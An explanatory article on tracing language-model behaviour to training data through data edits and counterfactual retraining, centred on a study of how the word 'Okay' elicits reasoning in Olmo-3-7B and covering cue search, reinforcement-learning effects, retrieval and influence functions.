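# Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data by editing the data and retraining

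## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data means finding out which of the documents the model learned from are responsible for something it does. The most direct method is to edit the documents, train the model again from the same starting point, and compare the two models. Researchers have used this method to study how models come to recall facts and why they show gender bias. In 2026 it also helped explain why a single word at the start of an answer can set off a chain of reasoning.

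That case comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), who studied Olmo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a single answer from the model is correct 42% of the time. When the researchers started each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", and let the model continue, accuracy rose to 78%. Supplying the start of an answer is called prefilling, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. A short opening that changes what the model does next is called a cue.

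"Okay" contains no mathematics and no instruction to think. But late in its training, Olmo-3-7B learned from many reasoning traces, documents in which another AI model writes out its reasoning before answering. Of 148,607 traces that Wang and colleagues counted, 82.5% open with "Okay". The obvious explanation is that the model learned from the traces that "Okay" comes before careful reasoning.

The explanation may well be right, but the count does not establish it, as the researchers themselves point out. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the same traces, yet it works nearly as well. After a short training run on unedited data, accuracy was 31.9% with "Okay", 30.4% with "Hmm" and 13.8% with no cue. "Okay" also improved accuracy before the model reached the stage of training that contains these traces. The traces and the cue may also have a common origin. People who are about to think aloud often begin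 with "okay", the AI models that wrote the traces learned from human writing, and Olmo learned from much the same kind of text. If so, the traces merely repeat an association that the model could have picked up elsewhere. A count of opening words describes one dataset and one model, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats, so the first word can affect everything after it.

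Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token of real documents better. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write one step of the process as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Xₜ)

Here θₜ₋₁ is the weights before the step, and Xₜ is the batch of documents used at step t. The loss L measures how badly the model predicted those documents. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way, and the learning rate η controls how far.

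Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order of the data matters as well as its content. Lesci and colleagues found that how strongly a model memorises a passage depends on when the passage appears in training. The result also depends on chance, because the initial weights and the shuffling of the documents are random. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices so that another run can repeat them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step, from which training can resume.

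Developers divide training into stages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report the following sequence:

- Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages, scientific papers and code.
- Mid-training continues on a further 100 billion tokens, which the developers selected to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering.
- A short extension teaches the model to handle long documents.

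The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been separately trained as an assistant. Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is updated to make rewarded answers, such as correct ones, more likely.

The boundaries between training stages are partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, a 2025 paper, notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages. A base model can therefore have been trained on a great deal of worked-out reasoning before any reinforcement learning.

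### The effect of an edit

Let D be a set of training data and B(D) the measured behaviour of the model that results from training on it. B might be accuracy on MATH-500 when the answer opens with "Okay". Let D′ be the same data after an edit. The causal effect of the edit is then

effect = B(D′) − B(D)

provided that everything else stays fixed: the starting checkpoint, the training recipe, the order of the documents and the random seed. If the second run also shuffled the documents differently, the difference would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the shuffle. Even with all of this fixed, two runs on identical data can differ slightly, so careful studies repeat them.

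The definition comes from the potential outcomes framework in statistics, which *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies to the stages of model training. An intervention's effect is the difference between two potential outcomes, one with the intervention and one without it. This difference is usually hard to measure because only one of the outcomes happens. For example, a patient who takes a drug cannot also go without it.

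With language models, the obstacle is mostly the cost of training. A researcher can copy a checkpoint, train one copy on the original data D and the other on the edited data D′, and observe both outcomes. The second run is called a counterfactual run. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of the mid-training data, accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, an effect of 34.8 percentage points. They compare this with Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments, in which dogs came to salivate at an arbitrary stimulus such as a bell.

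Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rewriting History* that a feature of the data can have an effect in this sense without being the only cause of the behaviour, and that the behaviour may persist after the feature is removed. In one experiment, they replaced documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", just before the point at which the model would have learned it. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed at least 30 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Documents that mention both halves were therefore a cause of the learning, but clearly not the only one.

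The effect is also specific to the edit, so a broad edit supports only a broad conclusion. When choosing mid-training data, Ettinger and colleagues compared a trial run on web text alone with one that also included two new sets of synthetic reasoning data. The reasoning data raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18.4% to 26.8%. This is good evidence that reasoning text improves a model's mathematics, but it doesn't show the effect of the word "Okay", because the two runs differed in whole documents, including their problems, methods and phrasing. To isolate the word's effect, an edit has to change the word without changing the reasoning around it.

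### Resemblance, production and dependence

We can ask three questions about a behaviour and a collection of documents: which documents resemble the behaviour, which could produce it, and which it depended on in the particular model being studied. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Resemblance is the easiest to establish. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool that finds passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. For one Olmo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds per answer. In one example, the model solved a competition problem, and the tool found one step of the solution verbatim in the training data: the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things out of ten. The model may have reproduced that line, or it may equally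 have learned to do such calculations from thousands of others and arrived at the same line independently. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between corroborative and contributive sources. A corroborative source supports what the model wrote. If the model gives the diameter of the Moon as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if it was never in the training data. A contributive source is a training document that influenced the model's answer, and it may have no obvious connection with the subject.

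In practice, the documents that support a fact do seem to differ from those that lead a model to recall it. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites an earlier study of influence functions, which estimate a document's effect without retraining. In that study, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked ones in only 30–55% of cases. Either the estimates are poor, or models recall facts partly because of documents that do not state them. The ranking alone is not enough to tell which, and the standard check is to retrain. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes how researchers test such estimates against models retrained on different subsets of the data.

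Whether documents of a certain kind could produce a behaviour is a general question about learning, which can be tested by training a model on such documents and checking whether the behaviour appears. The "chicken" experiment tests this for reasoning cues. "Chicken" did not elicit reasoning before the edit, so its new effect must come from the edit. Text that repeatedly pairs a word with reasoning is evidently enough to turn that word into a cue, at least when training starts from this checkpoint. This does not show that "Okay" acquired its effect in the same way, because many different documents may be able to teach the same thing. "Okay" was effective early, which suggests that other documents had already begun to teach the model this cue.

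Dependence concerns the history of one model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that most methods for attributing behaviour to data predict what a newly trained model would do on average over the random choices in training, rather than what a training example did to a specific model. To study a specific model, they fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so that differences in behaviour can come only from differences in the data. For "Okay", the corresponding experiment removes or changes the suspect documents and repeats the rest of the training exactly. If the cue still has its effect, the model did not need those documents, even if they could have produced the effect by themselves.

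Most of the runs by Wang and colleagues concern a model similar to the released one, not the released model itself. They used 10 billion tokens of mid-training instead of the released model's 100 billion, and compared the edited runs with an unedited run of the same short length. They also ran the "chicken" edit once at full length, and the cue effect was still there, so using shorter runs seems reasonable.

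### Why the method needs fully open models

An outsider cannot run these experiments on most language models. Nadkarni and colleagues say the experiments require checkpoints from the middle of training, the optimiser's state at each checkpoint, the training data in its original order, and a test of the behaviour. The optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, and its state includes running averages of past gradients. Without this state, a new run cannot resume exactly where the old one stopped. The researcher also needs the training code and settings.

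Many developers publish only the final weights. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 models or groups of models. None of the 27 classed as open-weight provided access to training code or enough information to reproduce the training data, while all 14 classed as open-source provided both. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because access to code and data helped determine the classes, but it shows how little researchers can learn about training from downloadable weights. For closed commercial models, only the developer could edit the data and retrain.

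Researchers often use the Olmo models for this work because their developers publish nearly everything. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which included more than 500 checkpoints and tools to reproduce the exact order of the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added the data for every stage and a 10-billion-token sample of the mid-training data for researchers with less computing power. Wang and colleagues used that sample.

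Intermediate checkpoints also make the method practical, because researchers don't have to retrain from scratch. Training the base version of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Few researchers could repeat that for every hypothesis. A run that starts from the last pretraining checkpoint and trains on 10 billion tokens processes roughly one six-hundredth as much text as pretraining.

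There are other fully open releases, including the models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), but a single missing item can weaken an experiment. When Wang and colleagues repeated their edits on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, its developers had not released the optimiser states for the checkpoint they needed, so they gave every run a fresh optimiser. The runs can still be compared with one another because they all share this change, but none exactly continues the original training.

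## Measuring what a cue does to the model

Before editing any data, a researcher needs an exact measure of the behaviour, the B in the definition above. It is easy to confuse how likely the model is to write a cue with how well the model answers once the cue is there.

Let x be the prompt, c the opening of the answer and y the rest of the answer. A model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

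p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the model opens with c, and p(y | x, c) is the probability of each possible continuation given that opening. A very unlikely opening can still have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B mathematics problems, the bare word "Okay" had a probability of about 0.00001 as the first token and ranked 542nd on average. When they supplied "Okay" as the opening, 74.9% of the answers were correct. The model's most probable opening, a full stop and a single line break, led to 26.2% correct answers.

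The model's ordinary accuracy is an average over the openings it happens to choose. Of 2,000 answers without a cue, 29% opened with a full stop and a blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% opened with a single line break (24.8% correct), and the remaining 15% with something else (45.6% correct). The weighted average is

0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 ≈ 41.5%

Answers that open with a blank line are correct more often, but this may be partly because the model writes a blank line mainly on problems that it finds easy. Easy problems are not the whole explanation, since on the 340 problems where the model used both the blank line and some other opening, the blank-line answers were correct 47 percentage points more often. This comparison is still observational because the model chose the openings itself, so it might not do better by choosing the blank line more often.

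Prefilling gives the model the same opening on every problem, so its own choice of opening no longer matters, and any difference from the no-cue baseline beyond the randomness of sampling is an effect of the opening. For their main results, Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem and reported pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Many of their control experiments used four answers per problem, which is why the no-cue baseline is sometimes 42.2% and sometimes 41.5%.

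### Finding a cue without an answer key

There are billions of possible two-token openings, so nobody can try them all. Wang and colleagues narrowed them down with a search that never looks at the correct answers:

1. Beam search builds openings one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. The researchers kept 40 at each step, stopped at two tokens, and ranked the results by their average probability over 100 training problems. The top 20 became candidates.
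2. For each candidate, the model wrote 16 continuations to each of 30 training problems. A program extracted the final answers and treated a missing answer as one more kind of answer.
3. The researchers would have discarded any opening that left answers missing much more often than no cue did (by over 10 percentage points), but no candidate failed this test.
4. For each candidate, they measured how much the 16 answers to a problem disagreed, averaged this over the 30 problems, and selected the opening with the least disagreement.

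The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If a share p(a) of the continuations end in answer a, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy of the answers is zero when they all agree and grows as they spread out. In an invented example, opening A leads the model to answer "12" fourteen times out of sixteen and "15" twice on one problem, while opening B leads it to give four different answers four times each. The entropy is 0.54 bits for A and 2 bits for B. On another problem, A splits evenly between two answers (1 bit) and B gives the same answer all sixteen times (0 bits). The average entropy over the two problems is 0.77 bits for A and 1.00 bits for B, so the search selects A.

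The measure is based on the idea that correct answers to a problem coincide, while mistakes tend to scatter. But entropy is just as low when all the answers are the same wrong one, so B's sixteen matching answers might all be wrong. For example, with Olmo-3-7B, an opening with the word "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of the 20 candidates, 0.80 bits against 1.46 with no cue, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 was 6.3%. In the example the researchers print, the model restates the problem and lists the steps without carrying them out.

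The selected opening (a full stop, a blank line and "Okay") had an entropy of 0.44 bits. To check the choice, Wang and colleagues scored 500 two-token openings against the correct answers. The selected opening ranked 8th of 501 conditions, including the no-cue baseline, and scored 77.3% against 78.4% for the best. The openings ranked above it were variants of "Alright" or consisted of formatting tokens.

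The search can still miss a good cue that the model rarely writes, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no cue. On SmolLM3-3B it selected an opening with the word "The" and never proposed "Okay", although "Okay" opens that model's reasoning traces. The omission made little difference on mathematics, where "Okay" scored 47% and "The" 51%, but on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, "Okay" scored 46% and "The" 22%.

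### The size of the effect

The table gives pass@1 in per cent for two base models without a cue, the same models with their selected cue, and versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The cue for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B is "Alright" followed by a comma. AMC 23 and AIME 2024 are sets of competition problems, and AIME 2024 is the harder set.

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | Olmo-3-7B, cue | Olmo-3-7B, after RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | Qwen3-14B, cue | Qwen3-14B, after RL |
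|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On MATH-500, adding a two-token cue raises the score about as much as reinforcement learning does. On AIME 2024, the cue produces all of that gain for Qwen but only about half of it for Olmo. It slightly lowers Qwen's score on programming.

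The cue mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve. Given 16 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, Olmo-3-7B solves 94.0% of the problems at least once without a cue and 95.4% with it. Without the cue, the model can solve nearly all of them but usually fails on a given attempt. On harder problems, the cue sometimes also increases the number of problems a model can solve. On AIME 2024, the share that Qwen3-14B solves at least once in 16 attempts rises from 37.9% to 61.5%.

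The cue also changes how the model writes. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 97% of Olmo's answers after "Okay" and 5% after "To", another fairly successful opening that leads to a textbook style of solution.

Without "Okay", the full stop and blank line give 76.6% accuracy, almost the same as the full cue. When the model writes a blank line on its own, it continues with "Okay" 95% of the time, so supplying the blank line usually produces the word as well. Putting a randomly chosen token after the blank line instead lowered accuracy to between 33% and 47%. The blank line evidently helps because of what the model tends to write after it.

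These effects vary a good deal between models. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta. With the prompt they used for Olmo, the grading program could not extract a final answer from 94% of Llama's responses, and no opening raised accuracy above 2%. When the prompt included four worked examples, accuracy was 18.7% without a cue, and every cue they tried lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions unprompted, gained only 2–3 points from its best openings, and "Okay" made it slightly worse.

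### Ruling out simpler explanations

An opening might help only because it is unusual and disrupts a bad pattern in the model's output. To test this, Wang and colleagues tried five pairs of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. With these openings, the model scored between 27% and 42%, no better than the baseline after allowing for sampling error.

Longer answers alone don't seem to explain the cue's effect, although this is a more serious possibility. Olmo's average answer grows from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens with the cue, which gives the model more room to work. But all ten random openings (the five pairs and the five tokens after a blank line) also made answers longer than the baseline, and none scored close to the cue. Some of the search's other candidates produced answers twice as long as those with the cue and still scored below the baseline.

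The researchers also cut every answer off after the same number of tokens and counted it as correct only if the right answer had appeared by then. At limits of 1,000 tokens or more, the cued answers were more accurate. They matched the accuracy of the reinforcement-learned model with about half its token limit. Without a cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the accuracy of a single cued answer.

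Length may well contribute, but the control shows that the cue has an advantage at equal length. A long answer that makes no progress clearly doesn't help.

The cue's effect also depends on its position. In this test, accuracy was 38% without "Okay", 69–71% with it inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, and only 23–30% with it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the text before the cue. By the third paragraph the model may have committed to a method, or even to an answer, but the experiment does not isolate the reason.

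The two-token cues also outperformed longer, more explicit instructions. The researchers produced these by adapting GEPA, a method in which another language model proposes improved prompts and learns from graded answers, to write openings. For Olmo it settled on "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0% on MATH-500. For Qwen3-14B it settled on a 64-token paragraph about careful, structured work, which scored 79.3%. Both scored lower than the two-token cues even though GEPA had access to the correct answers. With only one run per model, this is weak evidence about GEPA in general, but it does show that an opening can elicit good reasoning without describing it.

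### What reinforcement learning did to the cue

Under this factorisation, training can improve accuracy by making good openings more likely, which changes p(c | x), or by improving what the model writes after a given opening, which changes p(y | x, c).

Wang and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. They used groups of 16. The update applies to every token of an answer, including the opening. If answers that open with "Okay" are correct more often than the rest, the model becomes more likely to open with "Okay", even if it learns nothing about mathematics.

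The probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. The researchers also gave the base model and the trained model identical text and compared their next-token predictions, which differed most at the first two positions of the answer and were similar after that.

To find out which change accounts for the gain, they let one model write the opening and the other continue. They counted as the opening everything up to the first blank line, plus the next two tokens. The accuracies on MATH-500 were:

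| | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's opening | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained model's opening | 77.7% | 75.1% |

Replacing the base model's opening with the trained model's adds 36.0 points when the base model continues and 31.4 points when the trained model continues. With either opening, changing which model continues shifts the score by less than 3 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4. Almost all of the gain on this benchmark therefore comes from the opening.

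One weakness of this test is that an opening, as defined here, can include an answer, because the base model often begins with a line break and then an answer line. If that answer is wrong, the test is unlikely to show what the trained model learned.

Other evidence supports the same reading. The researchers altered one weight matrix in the base model's last layer to make the cue likely while disturbing ordinary text as little as possible. Without any reinforcement learning, the edited model was nearly as accurate as the prefilled one. When they trained with the cue already supplied, accuracy started high and barely improved.

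The gain can be narrow, as it was in a larger model, Olmo-3-32B. After reinforcement learning, it scored 89.7% with the prompt used in training, and adding the cue made no difference. With a different prompt it scored only 54.3%, and the cue raised that to 92.4%. Apparently the model had learned to produce a good opening in response to the training prompt but often failed to do so with the other one.

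### Whether training added new abilities

Wang and colleagues conclude that we should distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do. Their results show that Olmo-3-7B could reason well about MATH-500 problems before any reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning mostly made it do so more often. Studies of harder problems suggest that reinforcement learning does more than teach models how to begin.

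Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised it to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. Replacing the base model's top token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, at roughly 4% of positions, raised it to 18.4%. All of these answers also began with "Alright", so the later substitutions added 5.2 points, more than the 3.2 from the opening alone.

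Those later choices are hard to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Most of the useful substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and how much they helped seems to depend on where they occurred.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base and trained versions differed most at the start of an answer, but large differences also occurred sporadically throughout. Inserting about 38 of the trained model's tokens into each answer raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of inserted tokens, so no single early choice accounted for the gain.

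This is compatible with the finding that the two models' predictions are similar after the opening. An answer contains thousands of tokens, and a few different choices can change the rest of it while hardly affecting the average. Harder problems probably leave more room for such choices, which would explain why the cue recovers all of Olmo's gain on MATH-500 but only half of it on AIME 2024.

Gains after the opening may not be new abilities either. At most of the positions in *Sparse but Critical* where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training made success more frequent but did not extend it to more problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4%.

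*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disputes this account. It argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple steps that a model has mastered into longer chains of reasoning it could not produce before. It cites studies of artificial tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target, in which training substantially increased the share of problems that a model solved within a fixed number of attempts. Such tasks let researchers control which skills the model starts with, which is difficult with ordinary mathematics. Both sides may be right about the cases they study. On MATH-500, the base model solves 94% of problems within 16 attempts, which leaves almost no room for a new ability to show.

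The type of training also matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the skills of reasoning models in their base models. They nudged the base model's internal activations towards a particular kind of step, such as checking a result, when the reasoning model would take such a step. This closed about 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when they were trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. They infer that imitation adds ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

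Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and they caution that longer pipelines with several stages of post-training may add abilities that no cue could elicit. They also expect cues to differ between models, because they see a cue as an association learned from data. Llama-3.1-8B has no effective cue, perhaps because so little of its training data had the right structure, but prefilling alone cannot test that.

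## Finding the documents that may be responsible

Once researchers have measured a cue's effect, they need to find training documents that might have caused it. A model has too many training documents for anyone to read them all or to retrain the model once without each one. Researchers therefore use search methods that need less computation to pick out documents worth editing. A search result is only a hypothesis, because every search method measures something other than a document's effect on the model.

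### Counting strings

Counting how often a string occurs takes the least compute of any method, since it needs only one pass through the text and doesn't involve the model. For the reasoning traces that Wang and colleagues counted, the table lists each opening's frequency and its accuracy after the short run on unedited data (the "base mix").

| Opening | Traces that open with it | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
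|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | 82.5% (about 122,600) | 31.9% |
| "Alright" | 6.2% (about 9,200) | 30.9% |
| "Hmm" | 0.009% (13) | 30.4% |
| No cue | – | 13.8% |

A word's effect does not appear to depend much on how many traces it opens. "Okay" opens over 9,000 times as many traces as "Hmm", but accuracy with "Okay" is only 1.5 points higher. The pattern is similar in SmolLM3-3B, where "Okay" opens 96% of the mathematical traces and all of the programming ones. After a run on unedited data, that model scored 19.3% with "Okay", 17.9% with "Hmm" and 5.4% with no cue.

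One problem is that the count measures the share of traces that open with "Okay", while next-token prediction depends on how often reasoning follows "Okay". Suppose 100,000 paragraphs open with "Okay" and 1,000 with "Hmm", and careful reasoning follows in 80% of each group. A model that learned these proportions would assign the same probability to reasoning after either word, although "Okay" is 100 times as common an opening.

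The count also includes only the first word of each trace. In one answer that Wang and colleagues print, Olmo opens with "Okay" and writes "Hmm" a few sentences later, so the traces probably contain "Hmm" far more than 13 times.

Earlier training matters too. Before mid-training, the model's most likely continuation was "so I'm not sure" after "Okay" and "I'm not sure what" after "Hmm". After training on the base mix, it continued both with "let's see". Plausibly, pretraining taught the model which words begin thinking aloud, and the traces taught it a better way to continue after any of them. If so, the traces matter a great deal, but how many of them open with a particular word does not. This would also explain why "Chicken" was useless as a cue before the edit. The model continued it with "and rabbit" before mid-training and "McNuggets" afterwards.

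### Retrieving related documents

A search can also start from a test question and look for related documents. The simplest method is to find documents in which key terms co-occur, such as those that mention both "Paris" and "France". This needs only a text search, but many matches are spurious because a document can mention both places without stating how they are related. Nadkarni and colleagues found that most of their matches were broadly relevant, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question. Documents that mention both terms made up 0.5–4.7% of the data they searched, and documents that mention either term made up 17–44%. Searching for either term misses fewer relevant documents, but editing nearly half the data reveals little about which documents matter.

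Many questions don't come down to a pair of names. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues used two ranking methods from search engines:

- BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, repetitions add less and less, and long documents lose points. It goes wrong when a document uses the same words about something else.
- Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the question and each document into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are. It can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the question, but it can also return documents on the right subject that don't contain the answer.

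Dense retrieval takes more compute because the network has to process every document. Only the simplest searches are practical for a whole pretraining corpus, which has billions of documents. BM25 was still the better guide here, since accuracy fell further in all six comparisons when the researchers removed the documents it ranked highest than when they removed those dense retrieval ranked highest.

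Retrieval works better for facts than for cues such as "Okay", which have no subject to narrow the search in the way that "Paris" and "France" do. A researcher could instead search for text that tends to follow the cue, such as "let me double-check". This would find documents written in the same style, but it would not show that training on them led the model to connect that style with "Okay".

Elazar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's "Factual" Predictions*, tried to turn counts of this kind into causal estimates without retraining. They worked from observational data alone and concluded that co-occurrence counts do influence which facts a model predicts. The difficulty for any such estimate is that something else may affect both the count and the prediction. Famous cities, for example, appear more often alongside their countries, and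 they also appear more often in general. The usual remedy is to compare cases that are alike in the other factor, u, and then average over its values:

P(correct | do(count = k)) = Σᵤ P(correct | count = k, u) P(u)

Here "do" means setting the count by intervention instead of observing it. The formula gives the right answer only if u includes every common cause. For "Okay", one such cause may be the human habit of saying it before thinking aloud. That habit seems hard to measure well enough to adjust for, and with one model and one set of traces, researchers have little to compare. Retraining avoids the problem because the researcher sets the data directly.

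### Influence functions

Influence functions take the model itself into account. They estimate how some quantity f would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a cue, f could be the log-probability of a well-reasoned solution y after the opening c, log p(y | x, c). Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set up the problem by giving one example z a small extra weight ε:

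θ(ε) = argmin [ R(θ) + ε L(θ, z) ]

Here R(θ) is the average loss over all N training examples, and θ(ε) is the set of weights that makes the total as small as possible. The estimate follows in four steps:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H dθ/dε + ∇L(θ, z) = 0. The matrix H is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of R and describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
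3. Solving for the change in the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z).
4. By the chain rule, the change in f is I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z).

The gradient ∇L determines the direction in which the example moves the weights. The inverse Hessian reduces this movement in directions where the other training data strongly constrain the weights. The gradient ∇f then converts the remaining movement into a change in behaviour. A positive score means giving the example more weight in training would increase f.

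To predict the effect of removing the example, we set ε to −1/N. The result is approximate even in very simple cases. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, four training values (1, 2, 3 and 6) and the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by −¼ × 3 = −0.75, to 2.25, but the new best θ is actually 2, the average of the remaining values.

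The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which isn't true of language models, so the Hessian may have no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the usual substitute is G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature under the standard loss. The damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists.

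The other difficulty is size. For a model with seven billion weights, the matrix has about 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC derives a set of directions from these two matrices and corrects the curvature along each direction using gradients from real examples. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 17 million weights, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 34 million in total.

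The search still takes a lot of computation, because it also needs a gradient for every candidate document. Computing those gradients takes about as much work as training on all the documents once.

### Whether influence estimates predict retraining

The obvious test is to remove an example, retrain and compare the result with the estimate. Bae, Ng and colleagues did this in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, removing a different random example in each of 20 runs. The table shows rank correlations between the estimated and actual changes in test loss. A value of 1 means the two put the examples in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

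| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the final weights | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates were useless for predicting the effect of retraining from scratch. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since one image among thousands has little effect, but the last column shows that the estimates do track the result of optimising the modified objective. The optimisation starts from the trained model and reduces the weight of one example, while penalising changes to the model's other predictions and to its weights. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate this result, rather than the effect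 of retraining without the example, which is what people usually want to know. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models.

That helps little in planning a data edit, where the aim is to know what retraining would do. The edits in this field also change thousands of documents at once. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the effect as linear rose sharply as they removed more examples.

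Results for large models are not much better. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples and checked whether the example with the highest influence on a harmful answer was harmful. When half the examples were harmful, the influence methods picked a harmful one in 92.5–95% of cases for Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, the best influence method did so in 7.3% of cases. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal representations of the examples, did so in about 98% of cases in both settings.

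This test favours methods based on resemblance, because it assumes that the harmful examples were the influential ones. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected for three other tasks. The examples chosen for their similar representations produced better models on two of the tasks, and there was no clear difference on the third.

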